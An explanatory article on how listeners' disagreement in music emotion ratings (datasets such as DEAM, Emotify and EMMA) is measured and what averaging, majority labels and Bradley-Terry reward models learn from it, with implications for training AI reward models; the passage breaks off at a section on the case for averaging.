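# Learning Human Values from Music Emotion Ratings When Listeners Disagree

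## Music emotion ratings, preference data and reward models

Music emotion recognition is the field of computing that trains models to predict which emotion people hear in a piece of music, or feel while it plays. Researchers play a song to a group of listeners and record a number or a word from each of them, called an affective label. Listeners often disagree. For example, ten people might rate how positive a slow piano song sounds on a scale from 1 to 9, with five answering 3 and five answering 7. A model that learns from this song needs a target for its output to match, and the ratings don't provide a single one, so someone has to decide how to handle the disagreement before training starts.

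Developers of chatbots and other generative systems ask annotators, the people who label data, to judge the systems' outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as those annotators would, and use the scores to train the first model or filter its outputs. This is a standard technique of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and prefer. Annotators disagree about chatbot answers, as listeners do about emotion in music, so developers have to choose what the reward model should learn from them. Music emotion datasets are relevant to that choice because several of them keep every listener's answer.

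### What listeners report

Most numerical scales in the field measure valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is, and arousal, which is how energetic or calm it is. Rage and elation are both high in arousal but sit at opposite ends of valence. The valence-arousal pair comes from the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model of emotion, the most popular numerical scheme among the datasets surveyed in *Are We There Yet?* (Kang and Herremans, 2024).

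*Developing a benchmark for emotional analysis of music* (Aljanaki, Yang and Soleymani, 2017) describes how researchers collected valence and arousal ratings for DEAM, a widely used dataset of 1,802 songs and excerpts. Paid crowd workers first rated valence and arousal continuously while the music played, in separate passes, on a scale from −10 to 10. They then gave each 45-second excerpt one overall rating for valence and one for arousal, on a nine-point scale. At least ten workers rated each excerpt in the 2013 and 2014 rounds, and five people rated each of the 58 full-length songs added in 2015.

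Other datasets use words to label emotions. The Geneva Emotional Music Scales, which psychologists designed for emotions that music produces, sort 45 terms into nine categories, including nostalgia, tenderness and tension. Neither format is clearly better. In *Music Emotion Recognition*, Gómez-Cañón, Cano and colleagues (2021) point out that words are ambiguous and too coarse to capture the range of human emotion, while a complex emotion such as nostalgia has no obvious place on a valence-arousal plane. Emotion words also don't always translate well. In *GlobalMood*, Lee, Çelen and colleagues (2025) let participants in five countries supply their own emotion terms and had other participants rate songs on them. The ratings shared a valence-arousal structure across all five countries, but some terms with the same dictionary translation had quite different rating patterns in different countries.

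A listener can also rate a song for either perceived emotion, which is the emotion she judges the music to express, or felt emotion, which is the emotion it produces in her. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues give the example of *Happy Birthday*. Most people call it happy because of its tempo and major key, but it may sadden a listener it reminds of someone who is no longer there. Only seven of the 47 datasets in Kang and Herremans's table record felt emotion. The distinction affects counts of disagreement, because a listener who answers "sad" about her own state does not contradict one who answers "happy" about the tune.

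### One row of a dataset

Emotify, an online game launched in 2013, recorded the emotions players felt while listening to 400 one-minute excerpts of rock, classical, pop and electronic music. Players marked up to three of the nine Geneva categories for each excerpt. According to the data sheet, *Description of the annotations*, each line of the file holds one participant's response to one song, with no averaging. The table below shows two invented lines in the file's real columns.

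| Column | Listener 1 | Listener 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Song and genre | no. 17, classical | no. 17, classical |
| Felt emotions with a 1 (the rest have a 0) | nostalgia, sadness | calmness |
| Mood before the game | good | good |
| Liking | 1 | 0 |
| Disliking | 0 | 1 |
| Age, gender, mother tongue | 24, female, Dutch | 51, male, English |

DEAM also comes in a more compressed form. Its manual, *DEAM* (Soleymani, Aljanaki and Yang, 2018), explains that the main files give the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each song's ratings, and that the raw annotations are available for people who want to combine them in other ways. The piano song with five 3s and five 7s would enter the main file with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. So would a song that seven listeners rated 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Researchers would need the raw annotations to see that listeners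 split into two camps over the first song but not the second.

Researchers still mostly use average ratings. *Concordance-Optimal Continuous Music Emotion Estimation* (November 2026) calls DEAM the standard benchmark for continuous prediction and lists the dataset's annotations as averages over the raters of each song.

### From choices to a reward model

Preference data for chatbots, by contrast, usually come from annotators who see a prompt and two outputs and pick the one they prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual pipeline in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' requests. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards outputs that score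 well.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(A)$ for the score of output A. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derives it from a simple model of choice. A person perceives each option's score plus some random noise and chooses the option with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this model gives the formula. The model assumes that each option has one score shared by everyone, so any variation in what people choose has to be treated as noise.

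Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices likely. The penalty for each choice is $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, and training lowers the average penalty over the dataset.

In an easy case, a music generator has produced two songs for the request "a cheerful song for a child's birthday", and all ten listeners who compare them choose song A. Before training, both songs score 0, so the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning, and the penalty per choice is 0.69. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. When A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the gap is 2, the predicted chance that A wins is 88%, and the penalty is 0.13. At a gap of 4, the chance is 98%. When listeners are unanimous, a wider gap always lowers the penalty a little further, so the gap keeps growing until training ends, unless the other songs that the same network has to score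 limit it.

Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would fit the ten choices as well as 1.5 and −0.5. Zeng and colleagues note more generally that such data do not determine a unique reward function, though fixing the score of one reference output can make it unique. A reward of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a 7 on DEAM's nine-point scale can at least be read against the scale's labelled ends.

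In the third step, developers adjust the generator to increase its average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal solution, the generator's new probability of producing an output is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward. Suppose the generator used to produce songs A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 2. With β at 1, A becomes about seven times as likely as B. Halving β raises the ratio to about 55. It therefore matters a great deal what the scores represent, because a modest lead among annotators can make the generator produce one kind of song almost exclusively.

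Developers can also use the reward model as a filter. In rejection sampling, which Lambert covers at length, they generate several outputs per prompt, score them, and train the generator further on the best. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest score, without training the generator further.

Reward models are already used in music generation. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator whose developers trained separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt, each with the pairwise penalty above. For *DRAGON* (2025), a method for tuning music generators, researchers collected ratings from 1 to 5 of AI-generated music and trained a reward model to predict them. Reward models can therefore be trained directly on ratings like those in emotion datasets, without pairwise comparisons.

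No published study appears to have done that with an actual music emotion dataset. The closest is Hasumi and Naptali (2026), *Aligning MusicLLM with Emotion using Instruction Tuning and Feedback-Driven Alignment*. They asked a language model that can process music to state a song's valence or arousal. The reward for each answer was minus its squared distance from the dataset's score. On DEAM, this raised the share of variation that the model accounted for from 26% to 55% for valence scores and from 38% to 56% for arousal scores. This reward is a fixed formula, not a learned model of anyone's judgement. They call it "verifiable", and a computer can indeed check the distance to the recorded score. For the piano song, with its average of 5, the answer "5" would earn the full reward, while "3" and "7" would each lose four points, even though every listener said 3 or 7.

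### Three treatments of disagreement

A developer with conflicting labels can train the model to predict a single value for each item, called a point target, such as the average rating or the majority word. For the piano song, which Anna rated 3 and Ben rated 7, the average is 5. The developer can instead use a distributional target, which is the whole spread of labels for the item, here half the ratings at 3 and half at 7. A third option is to predict the label a particular listener or group of listeners would give, here 3 for Anna and 7 for Ben.

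Emotion research already had these options. A 2019 survey, *Affective Computing for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multimedia Data*, sorts the labels of music datasets into dominant category, average value, personalised emotion and emotion distribution. The first two are point targets. Extending these options to reward models is a small inference, since a reward model can also return one score for everybody, a spread of scores, or a score that depends on the person.

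Which of them is right depends partly on what the model is for. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues warn that a system with perfect accuracy on averaged labels has learned to predict the average annotation, "and not the perception of an individual user". That is a problem for making personal playlists, but it may not be for adding rough mood tags to a film library.

### Why music is a useful test case

In the basic format that Zeng and colleagues give, a preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred output and the rejected one. This format doesn't record who made the choice or whether other people would agree. Music emotion data contain more of this information. In Emotify, an average of 48 people annotated each song in one subset and 16 in the other. GlobalMood has 988,925 ratings from 2,519 people for 1,180 songs, or roughly 840 ratings per song, spread over many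 emotion terms. With that many ratings, a researcher can withhold some listeners' ratings from a model and test how well the model predicts them.

Low agreement is also normal, and doesn't mean that a dataset is faulty. When *Known Music, Unknown Response* (2026) randomly split DEAM's raters into two halves, the halves' average changes in arousal over ten seconds reached a concordance of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is surely due to carelessness or misunderstanding, which is why DEAM's makers tested workers before hiring them. But no outside fact shows who is right about the rest. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) contrasts music with text, where a checker can at least look up whether a statement is true. In its example, a retro guitar solo and techno pop fit a request for "upbeat workout music" equally well.

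Chatbot answers are often plainly true or false, which limits the comparison with music, but less than it seems to. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while checkable tasks such as mathematics increasingly go to a separate kind of training with automatic verification. The judgments left to the reward model are closer to music than to arithmetic. A better reason for caution is that it matters little whether a song is wistful or serene, and people who don't care about that difference may still care about a moral or political one.

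Emotion ratings don't measure how much listeners value a song. A listener may give a song the lowest possible valence because it sounds bleak, and love it for that. Emotify records liking in a separate column, and DEAM includes separate liking ratings collected in 2014 and 2015. The difference is easy to overlook when emotion ratings have the same format as preference data. In MusAV, one of the datasets in Kang and Herremans's survey, annotators compare two tracks and judge which is higher in valence or arousal. A developer could fit a Bradley-Terry model to the valence comparisons, but its scores would rank songs by how positive they sound, not by how much anyone wants to hear them.

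## What listener disagreement is made of and how it is measured

Anna rated the slow piano song 3 for valence and Ben rated it 7. Perhaps one of them wasn't listening. Perhaps Ben gives high numbers to everything, or Anna reported her own mood while Ben judged the music. The song may be bittersweet, and either of them might have answered 3 or 7 on another day. Or Ben may consistently hear warmth where Anna hears gloom. The explanation matters because a developer should delete a careless rating and can correct for a habit of giving high numbers, but a model could learn a lasting difference between listeners.

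Two numbers can't settle this, but a simple equation shows what further data would help. Write listener $j$'s rating of song $i$ on occasion $t$ as

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + s_i + p_j + d_{ij} + e_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, and $s_i$ is how far everyone's ratings of this song lie above or below it. The listener's general tendency to rate high or low is $p_j$, her particular response to this song is $d_{ij}$, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever changes between occasions. If Anna and Ben rate many songs, we can estimate $p_j$, because it raises or lowers all of a listener's ratings together. If they rate the same songs twice, we can separate $d_{ij}$ from $e_{ijt}$, because only $e_{ijt}$ changes between the two ratings.

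*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* splits people's ratings of voices and faces in this way and counts only $d_{ij}$ as evidence of personal differences. A high $p_j$ is ambiguous because the person might find most voices attractive or might just tend to give high ratings.

### Carelessness and misread questions

Some participants in online studies pay little attention. For *MERP*, Koh, Cheuk and colleagues (2022) had 452 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, track valence and arousal with a mouse while songs played. They kept 277. They excluded people who gave impossible answers, such as a negative number of years of musical training, and people whose recordings were the wrong length. In the last check, they removed 81 people based on four DEAM excerpts that every participant had rated. These people's ratings differed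 from DEAM's average by more than two standard deviations for at least half of any one excerpt.

Checking how far a worker's ratings fall from the average cannot distinguish a careless worker from an attentive one who hears music unusually, and that distance is what a study of disagreement sets out to measure. A negative number of years of piano lessons is a mistake regardless of how someone hears music. Mouse movements give better evidence of carelessness than distance from the average. The pointer started at the centre of the valence-arousal plane, and workers without Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification left a large share of their arousal ratings near it. Koh and colleagues suggest that these workers may have moved the mouse less or responded later. About 73% of the Indian participants lacked the qualification, so an apparent difference between countries in these data may partly be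 a difference in effort.

Other listeners pay attention but confuse the emotion they feel with the emotion they perceive in the music. In *Music evokes vicarious emotions in listeners*, 44 people rated both. Sad music scored 2.50 for perceived tragic emotion and 2.08 for felt tragic emotion, and listeners felt more romantic and more cheerful than they judged the music to be. A review, *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, found that when the two ratings differ, felt emotion is nearly always weaker. In one experiment it covers, people rated music they had chosen themselves at about 7 out of 10 for both felt and expressed pleasure. For music the experimenters had chosen, expressed pleasure stayed at about 7 and felt pleasure fell to 4. Confusing the two could therefore distort ratings most in emotion datasets, where researchers usually choose the songs.

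Researchers can check whether listeners confuse felt and perceived emotion by asking each listener about both, or by rewording the instructions and seeing whether the ratings agree more. For *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*, Strauss, Vigl and colleagues (2024) told listeners to report felt emotion and explained that a funeral march may sound sad without making anyone feel sad. They still suspect that some listeners who felt little reported what they perceived instead.

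### Three ways to measure agreement

An agreement coefficient condenses a table of ratings into one number. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two listeners' ratings of the same song, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table, whichever songs they belong to. Perfect agreement gives a coefficient of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

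Cronbach's alpha asks whether listeners' ratings rise and fall together. For $k$ listeners,

$$\alpha_C = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j v_j}{v_{\text{sum}}}\right),$$

where $v_j$ is the variance of listener $j$'s ratings over the songs and $v_{\text{sum}}$ is the variance of the totals that result from adding up all the listeners' ratings of each song. If one listener's high ratings coincide with another's, the totals vary a lot and alpha is high.

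Suppose Anna and Ben rate three more songs.

| | Piano song | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Ben is 4 points above Anna every time, so $D_o$ is 16. The average squared difference over all 28 pairs of the eight ratings is 12. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 16/12, or −0.33, which is worse than chance. For Cronbach's alpha, each listener's ratings have a variance of 1.67 and the totals have a variance of 6.67, which gives 2 × (1 − 3.33/6.67), or 1, which is perfect agreement. The results differ because Krippendorff's alpha counts Ben's constant 4 points as disagreement and Cronbach's alpha ignores them.

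With these extra songs, a habit of giving high numbers looks like a good, though not certain, explanation for the original 3 and 7. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, point out that a rater who scores every item two points below the average may use the scale differently or may think less of every item. Asking which of two songs sounds more positive avoids this problem, because $p_j$ adds the same amount to both songs and cancels out. Pairwise preference data have this advantage over ratings, but comparisons can still be affected by carelessness or a misread question.

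Krippendorff's alpha also depends on how much the songs differ. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy rated how salty, sweet, bitter or sour pieces of music sounded. Two Italian listeners' ratings of the same piece differed on average by 0.267 of the scale, the smallest gap of the three countries. Yet Italy had the lowest alpha, at 0.10, compared with 0.15 for Japan and 0.19 for Argentina. This can happen when a group gives similar ratings to all the pieces, because the disagreement expected by chance is then also small.

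The third measure is split-half reliability. A researcher divides the listeners into two random halves, averages each half's ratings of every song, and correlates the two sets of averages. Like Cronbach's alpha, it describes how stable the average is, and an average can be very stable even when individuals differ a great deal. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ listeners when two single listeners typically correlate at $r$:

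$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

If the average correlation between two listeners, $r$, is only 0.1, the mean rating has a reliability of 0.53 with ten listeners and 0.92 with a hundred. Published studies also find reliable averages when individuals disagree. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of images, reports a split-half reliability of 0.976 for average beauty ratings, although individuals' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.40. Bruder and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alphas of 0.90 to 0.95 for ratings of how much people liked singing and speaking voices, but concluded that taste in voices is mostly personal. They call Cronbach's alpha an inadequate measure of agreement between raters.

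Alpha is a reasonable measure for someone who wants only the average rating. *Using perceptually defined music features in music information retrieval* (2014) used it for that purpose. Its listeners agreed less about complex features such as rhythmic complexity, but the high alphas suggested that the mean was still a fair estimate of how a larger population would rate them. For a developer who trains a model on average ratings, a high alpha means that a new group of listeners would produce a similar target, though that target may not match any individual listener's ratings.

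Many studies report an intraclass correlation instead, which can describe either single raters or the average of a group. *Cross-cultural Mood Perception in Pop Songs* (2021) calculated it for groups of about ten raters and got nearly the same values as with split-half correlations. In *The Eye is Listening*, the coefficient for the average of 30 listeners was high for arousal (0.92) and moderate for pleasantness (0.67). By the Spearman-Brown formula, two single listeners would correlate at about 0.28 for arousal and only 0.06 for pleasantness, a much larger relative difference than the one between the group averages.

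### DEAM's consistency figures

Agreement among DEAM's raters rose sharply in the third year, 2015, when Aljanaki and colleagues changed their procedure. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk with a test that combined multiple-choice questions and written answers, paid them about $8 an hour, and checked the agreement within each batch of ratings before letting workers start the next. For 2015, they recruited three of the five raters from the most successful earlier workers, and the other two worked in the laboratory. These raters also listened to each song once before rating it.

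The consistency figures are for the continuous ratings, not the overall ones. The table shows the mean Cronbach's alpha for each year, and how much of the variation in a song's ratings could be explained by a single smooth curve over time shared by all its raters.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music (1,802 songs in all) | 744 excerpts | 1,000 excerpts | 58 full songs |
| Raters per song | at least 10 | at least 10 | 5 |
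| Arousal, Cronbach's alpha | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Arousal, shared curve | 13% | 14% | 44% |
| Valence, Cronbach's alpha | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Valence, shared curve | 13% | 10% | 37% |

The alpha of 0.28 measures whether raters moved up and down at the same times within a song, not whether they agreed on which songs are energetic. The researchers calculated alpha separately for each song, with moments in the song taking the place of the four songs in Anna and Ben's table. If ten people hear a steady dance track and all hold the pointer near the top, with small random wobbles, alpha will be close to 0 even though they agree about the track. The coefficient of 0.92 in *The Eye is Listening* compares whole excerpts with one another, so it doesn't contradict the 0.28. DEAM's manual likewise advises that the overall ratings "should be fine for all the songs" and warns only about the continuous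 ones.

Aljanaki and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement in 2015 to the laboratory workers, the complete songs and the preliminary listening. If they are right, much of the earlier disagreement came from the method, since better working conditions wouldn't change what people hear in music. The size of the rise gives their explanation some support, because Cronbach's alpha normally falls with fewer raters, but here it doubled while the number of raters halved. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the typical correlation between two raters' arousal curves rose from about 0.04 in 2013 to about 0.28 in 2015. These figures are rough because they come from averages over songs that varied widely.

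But the music also changed, because the researchers picked the 2015 songs for their varying emotion, using an existing prediction algorithm and then their own judgement. A song that moves from a quiet verse to a loud chorus gives raters a shared change to follow, which raises alpha even if the raters are no better. Length could also matter, since ratings took about 13 seconds to start converging, which is more than a quarter of a 45-second excerpt but only about a twentieth of an average 2015 song. This delay was similar in 2013, so the preliminary listening did not shorten it, which is slight evidence against preliminary listening as an explanation.

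The choice of raters is harder to interpret because the researchers checked workers' agreement before promoting them. The "most successful" workers may have been the most careful, or they may have been the ones who heard the music most like everyone else. If they were the latter, selecting them removed real differences between listeners rather than error.

The 2015 figures make it likely that some of the earlier disagreement came from the task and the clips, but they don't show how much. Having both kinds of rater use both procedures on the same songs would show this.

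### Agreement about felt emotion in EMMA

EMMA used more listeners and a finer vocabulary. Strauss and colleagues collected ratings of 364 excerpts of classical music, pop and hip-hop from an average of 29 listeners per excerpt. After a first hearing, listeners heard the excerpt again and chose any of the 45 terms of the Geneva scale that matched their feelings, then rated the intensity of each from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation for the averaged ratings had a mean of 0.68 over the 45 terms and 0.80 over the nine broader categories. Agreement was higher when the same answers were grouped into broader categories, presumably because one listener's "relaxed" and another's "serene" fall into the same category.

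The researchers used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how the coefficient would change with the number of listeners. Five listeners would give a mean of 0.49, ten 0.64, twenty 0.76 and thirty 0.81. They recommend 10 to 20 listeners for most excerpts. The five-listener figure implies a correlation of only about 0.16 between two individuals, so EMMA's "good" agreement again comes largely from averaging across listeners.

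These coefficients measure whether listeners gave an excerpt similar emotion profiles, such as high joy and low sadness. Across the collection, joyful activation averaged 19.8 out of 100 and sadness 3.2. Two people who ignored the music but knew that it seldom makes anyone sad would therefore agree to some extent.

Agreement also varied between excerpts, from −0.25 to 0.97 over the nine categories. The listeners were broadly similar throughout, so much of that range must come from the music. Pop songs were common among the 5% of excerpts with the most agreement, and classical vocal pieces among the 5% with the least. Listeners also agreed more about excerpts they liked (a correlation of 0.25), though Aljanaki and colleagues found no such effect of average liking in DEAM. An excerpt with low agreement may be ambiguous, but EMMA's listeners rated each excerpt only once, so the data can't show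 whether individuals wavered between two readings or each settled on one.

### Estimating each annotator's habits

An item response model takes the ratings apart instead of summarising them. Psychologists developed these models for exams, to estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Nakano and Goto (2024), in *Using Item Response Theory to Aggregate Music Annotation Results of Multiple Annotators*, apply them to songs and annotators. For a yes-or-no tag such as "pop", the chance that annotator $j$ applies the tag to song $i$ is

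$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

The song's score $\theta_i$ measures how strongly the tag fits. The threshold $b_j$ is the annotator's severity, or how well a tag must fit before she uses it. When the slope $a_j$ is 1 and the song's score is 0, an annotator with a threshold of −1 applies the tag 73% of the time, and one with a threshold of 1 applies it 27% of the time. The slope is the annotator's consistency. If her threshold is 0 and her slope is 3, she tags 95% of songs that score 1 and 5% of songs that score −1. If her slope is 0.2, she tags 55% and 45%, so her tags carry almost no information about the songs.

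Six music experts, in two groups of three, applied 81 tags for genre, mood and theme. A model that gave each expert a separate threshold for applying a tag predicted held-out tags better than one with a shared threshold in 109 of 162 comparisons. Also letting consistency differ between experts improved on separate thresholds in only eight. The experts may still have differed in consistency, but three people and 60 songs provide little data for estimating the extra parameters.

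The results for ratings were clearer. Ten experts scored 140 singing performances from 1 to 7, with a written description and recorded examples for every score, but they still used the scale differently. On all six aspects of singing, the best model gave each expert their own starting point, distance between neighbouring scores, and consistency. Emotion scales rarely come with recorded examples for each number, so listeners probably differ at least as much in how they use valence and arousal scales, though this is an inference from the singing ratings.

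The model is based on the assumption that each song has one true score, which everyone perceives with more or less error. If Ben consistently hears minor keys as warm, his ratings won't follow the shared scores and he will get a low $a_j$, which marks him as inconsistent even though he only hears the music differently. A developer who gives less weight to annotators with a low $a_j$ may therefore discount a reliable minority along with careless listeners.

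### Asking the same listener again

Repeat ratings can separate people's inconsistency with themselves from their lasting differences with each other. They also set a ceiling on agreement, since people can hardly match each other more closely than they match themselves. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated unfamiliar faces twice. For gender, their own ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's at 0.79, so nearly all of the stable judgement was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so people were less consistent in their own judgements and also had lasting differences with each other.

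The music studies closest to this design asked people to judge the similarity between songs, then repeated the test two weeks later. In both experiments in Flexer, Lallai and Rašl's *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation* (2021), participants agreed with their earlier selves more than with each other, even though the researchers had chosen people of similar age and musical background. A pilot study, *Can We Increase Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Modeling General Music Similarity?* (2019), had the same result. The disagreement was therefore only partly stable, and in the 2021 study the listener's mood on the day affected how well the two sets of answers matched.

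To measure this split for liking, Bruder and colleagues had 62 people rate 330 recordings of singing and speech twice, no more than two weeks apart. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.49 on average, ranging from −0.13 to 0.78 across people. The researchers then set aside the variation that didn't persist between the two sessions and divided the rest into shared taste ($s_i$ in the equation above) and private taste ($d_{ij}$). Private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of this remaining variation, depending on the style of singing or speech. The share was 80% to 90% when they also counted a person's tendency to rate everything high or low ($p_j$) as private taste.

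Emotion ratings may well be steadier than liking. Wu, Huang and Jin (2025), in *Development and validation of a standardized emotional music database*, hid repeated excerpts in a one-hour session and found correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.89 for arousal. But listeners could have remembered their answers, and it's unclear from the paper whether the correlations are between individual ratings or between averages over participants, which would be much more stable. In *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, people named the emotion in the same sung clips twice. Their chance-corrected agreement with themselves was 0.77 for strong expressions and 0.68 for normal ones. Felt emotion seems less steady. In *Variability in Prefrontal Hemodynamic Response during Exposure to Repeated Self-Selected Music Excerpts*, participants heard music of their own choosing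 four times, and their reported valence and arousal varied from one hearing to the next.

A listener may rate the same song differently at different times because she is careless or because the song is ambiguous. Her other ratings, and other listeners' ratings of the song, help to tell which. If she is careless, her ratings of all songs will tend to change. If the song is ambiguous, its ratings will change even among listeners who rate other songs consistently. Ambiguity can also produce stable disagreement, for example if Anna always attends to the minor key and Ben to the gentle touch. This disagreement comes from the song and the listeners together.

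### What a coefficient says about causes

An agreement coefficient for averaged ratings indicates how far the training target would shift with a new group of listeners, and one for single raters indicates how well one person's answer predicts another's. Neither identifies why listeners disagree. If two listeners give random valence ratings throughout a song, Cronbach's alpha will tend to be around 0. If their curves are mirror images, so that one hears hope whenever the other hears dread, alpha is far below 0, but the DEAM dataset records all negative values as 0. The two songs would then have about the same recorded alpha, even though the first song's ratings are useless and the second's show complete disagreement.

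High agreement can also mislead. Agreement rises when researchers remove listeners whose ratings are far from the average, and it would rise if all the listeners misread the instructions in the same way. Strauss and colleagues add that researchers who want to study individual differences should choose music on which agreement is not too high. To learn why Anna and Ben differ, a researcher needs their separate ratings with an identifier for each listener, their ratings of enough other songs to show their rating habits, and at least a few songs that both of them rated again on another day.

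## What a model learns from the average or majority rating

Ten listeners rate the valence of a waltz on a scale from 1 to 9. Five hear a lively dance and give it 8, and five hear something sinister and give it 2. Ten listeners also rate a piece of hotel lobby music, and all of them give it 5. Both pieces have an average valence of 5, although nobody gave the waltz that rating, so a model trained only on averages learns to score them the same. DEAM's main files also include standard deviations, which would distinguish the two pieces, but such a model isn't trained on them.

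### Why squared error leads to the mean

Models that predict numbers usually learn by reducing their squared error, which is the square of the gap between the prediction and the recorded rating. If a model predicts $m$ for the waltz, its average squared error over the ten listeners is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8-m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2-m)^2 = (m-5)^2 + 9.$$

The error is smallest when $m$ is 5. The remaining error of 9 is the variance of the ratings, which no single prediction can reduce. A prediction of 8 would be right for five listeners but would miss the other five by six points each, so its average squared error would be 18.

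The same holds for any set of ratings. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, splits the squared error of a model $f$, which receives the audio $x$ and predicts a rating $t$, into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[t \mid x])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(t \mid x)\big].$$

Only the first part depends on the model. It is zero when the model predicts $\mathbb{E}[t \mid x]$, the mean rating given the audio, so a flexible enough model with enough data will learn to predict that mean.

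Releasing the raw ratings is therefore not enough to preserve the disagreement. A developer could train on the waltz's ten separate ratings instead of their average, but a model trained with squared error would still learn 5. The error left over after training doesn't reveal the two camps either, because it equals the average variance over the whole dataset. For the waltz and the lobby music together it would be 4.5, which matches the variance of neither piece. Bishop points out that squared error also can't distinguish two camps from a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

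*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023), a paper on forecasting, notes that absolute error, the size of the gap between prediction and outcome, rewards predicting the median instead of the mean. For the waltz, every prediction from 2 to 8 has the same average absolute error, 3. If one listener changed a rating of 2 to 8, the median would become 8 and the mean 5.6. The median would then match a rating that people gave, but it would not reflect the four listeners who still chose 2.

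Bishop warns that the average of several correct values may not be correct. In one of his examples, a robot arm can reach the same point with its elbow up or down. If a network averages the two sets of joint angles, the arm ends up somewhere else. Whether 5 is a bad answer for the waltz depends on how the system uses it. If the system has to show everyone the same number, and large errors are much worse than small ones, 5 is the best choice. If it is choosing cheerful songs for individual listeners, a score of 5 would exclude a waltz that half of them find very cheerful.

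### What majority labels leave out

When listeners choose words instead of numbers, developers often keep only the most common word. If six of ten listeners call a song happy and four call it tense, the dataset lists it as happy, as it would if all ten had agreed.

A model that trains on all ten labels can instead learn that 60% of listeners call the song happy. The usual penalty for categories, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Bishop shows that this penalty also leads to an average, and the average of yes-or-no answers is the share of people who said yes. Averaging category labels therefore keeps the split between listeners that averaging hides in the waltz's numerical ratings.

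*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that a model trained on majority labels learns the chance that a majority will choose a label, which is usually higher than the chance that one person will. Suppose each listener independently has a 60% chance of calling a song happy. A majority will then call it happy 68% of the time with five listeners, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. The model's probability therefore becomes a worse guide to any one listener's answer as the developer recruits more listeners.

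The same theory also gives a reason to use majority labels when the developer may be wrong about how people make errors. If the developer's assumptions are right, training on all the labels is more efficient. With $m$ labellers per item, the variance of the learned classification rule then shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for majority labels. If the assumptions are wrong, adding labellers may barely improve a model trained on all the labels, while a model trained on majority labels still improves at the slower rate. Cheng and colleagues assume that all labellers share one underlying rule and depart from it independently, so their result doesn't cover listeners who apply different rules, such as one who judges mood by key and another by tempo.

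Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that annotators commonly disagree in subjective tasks, including labelling emotion and hate speech. Annotators may disagree systematically because of their biases and values, and a majority vote or average often hides this.

### The case for averaging

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of several hundred guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. People guessed too high or too low for different reasons, and their errors largely cancelled out.

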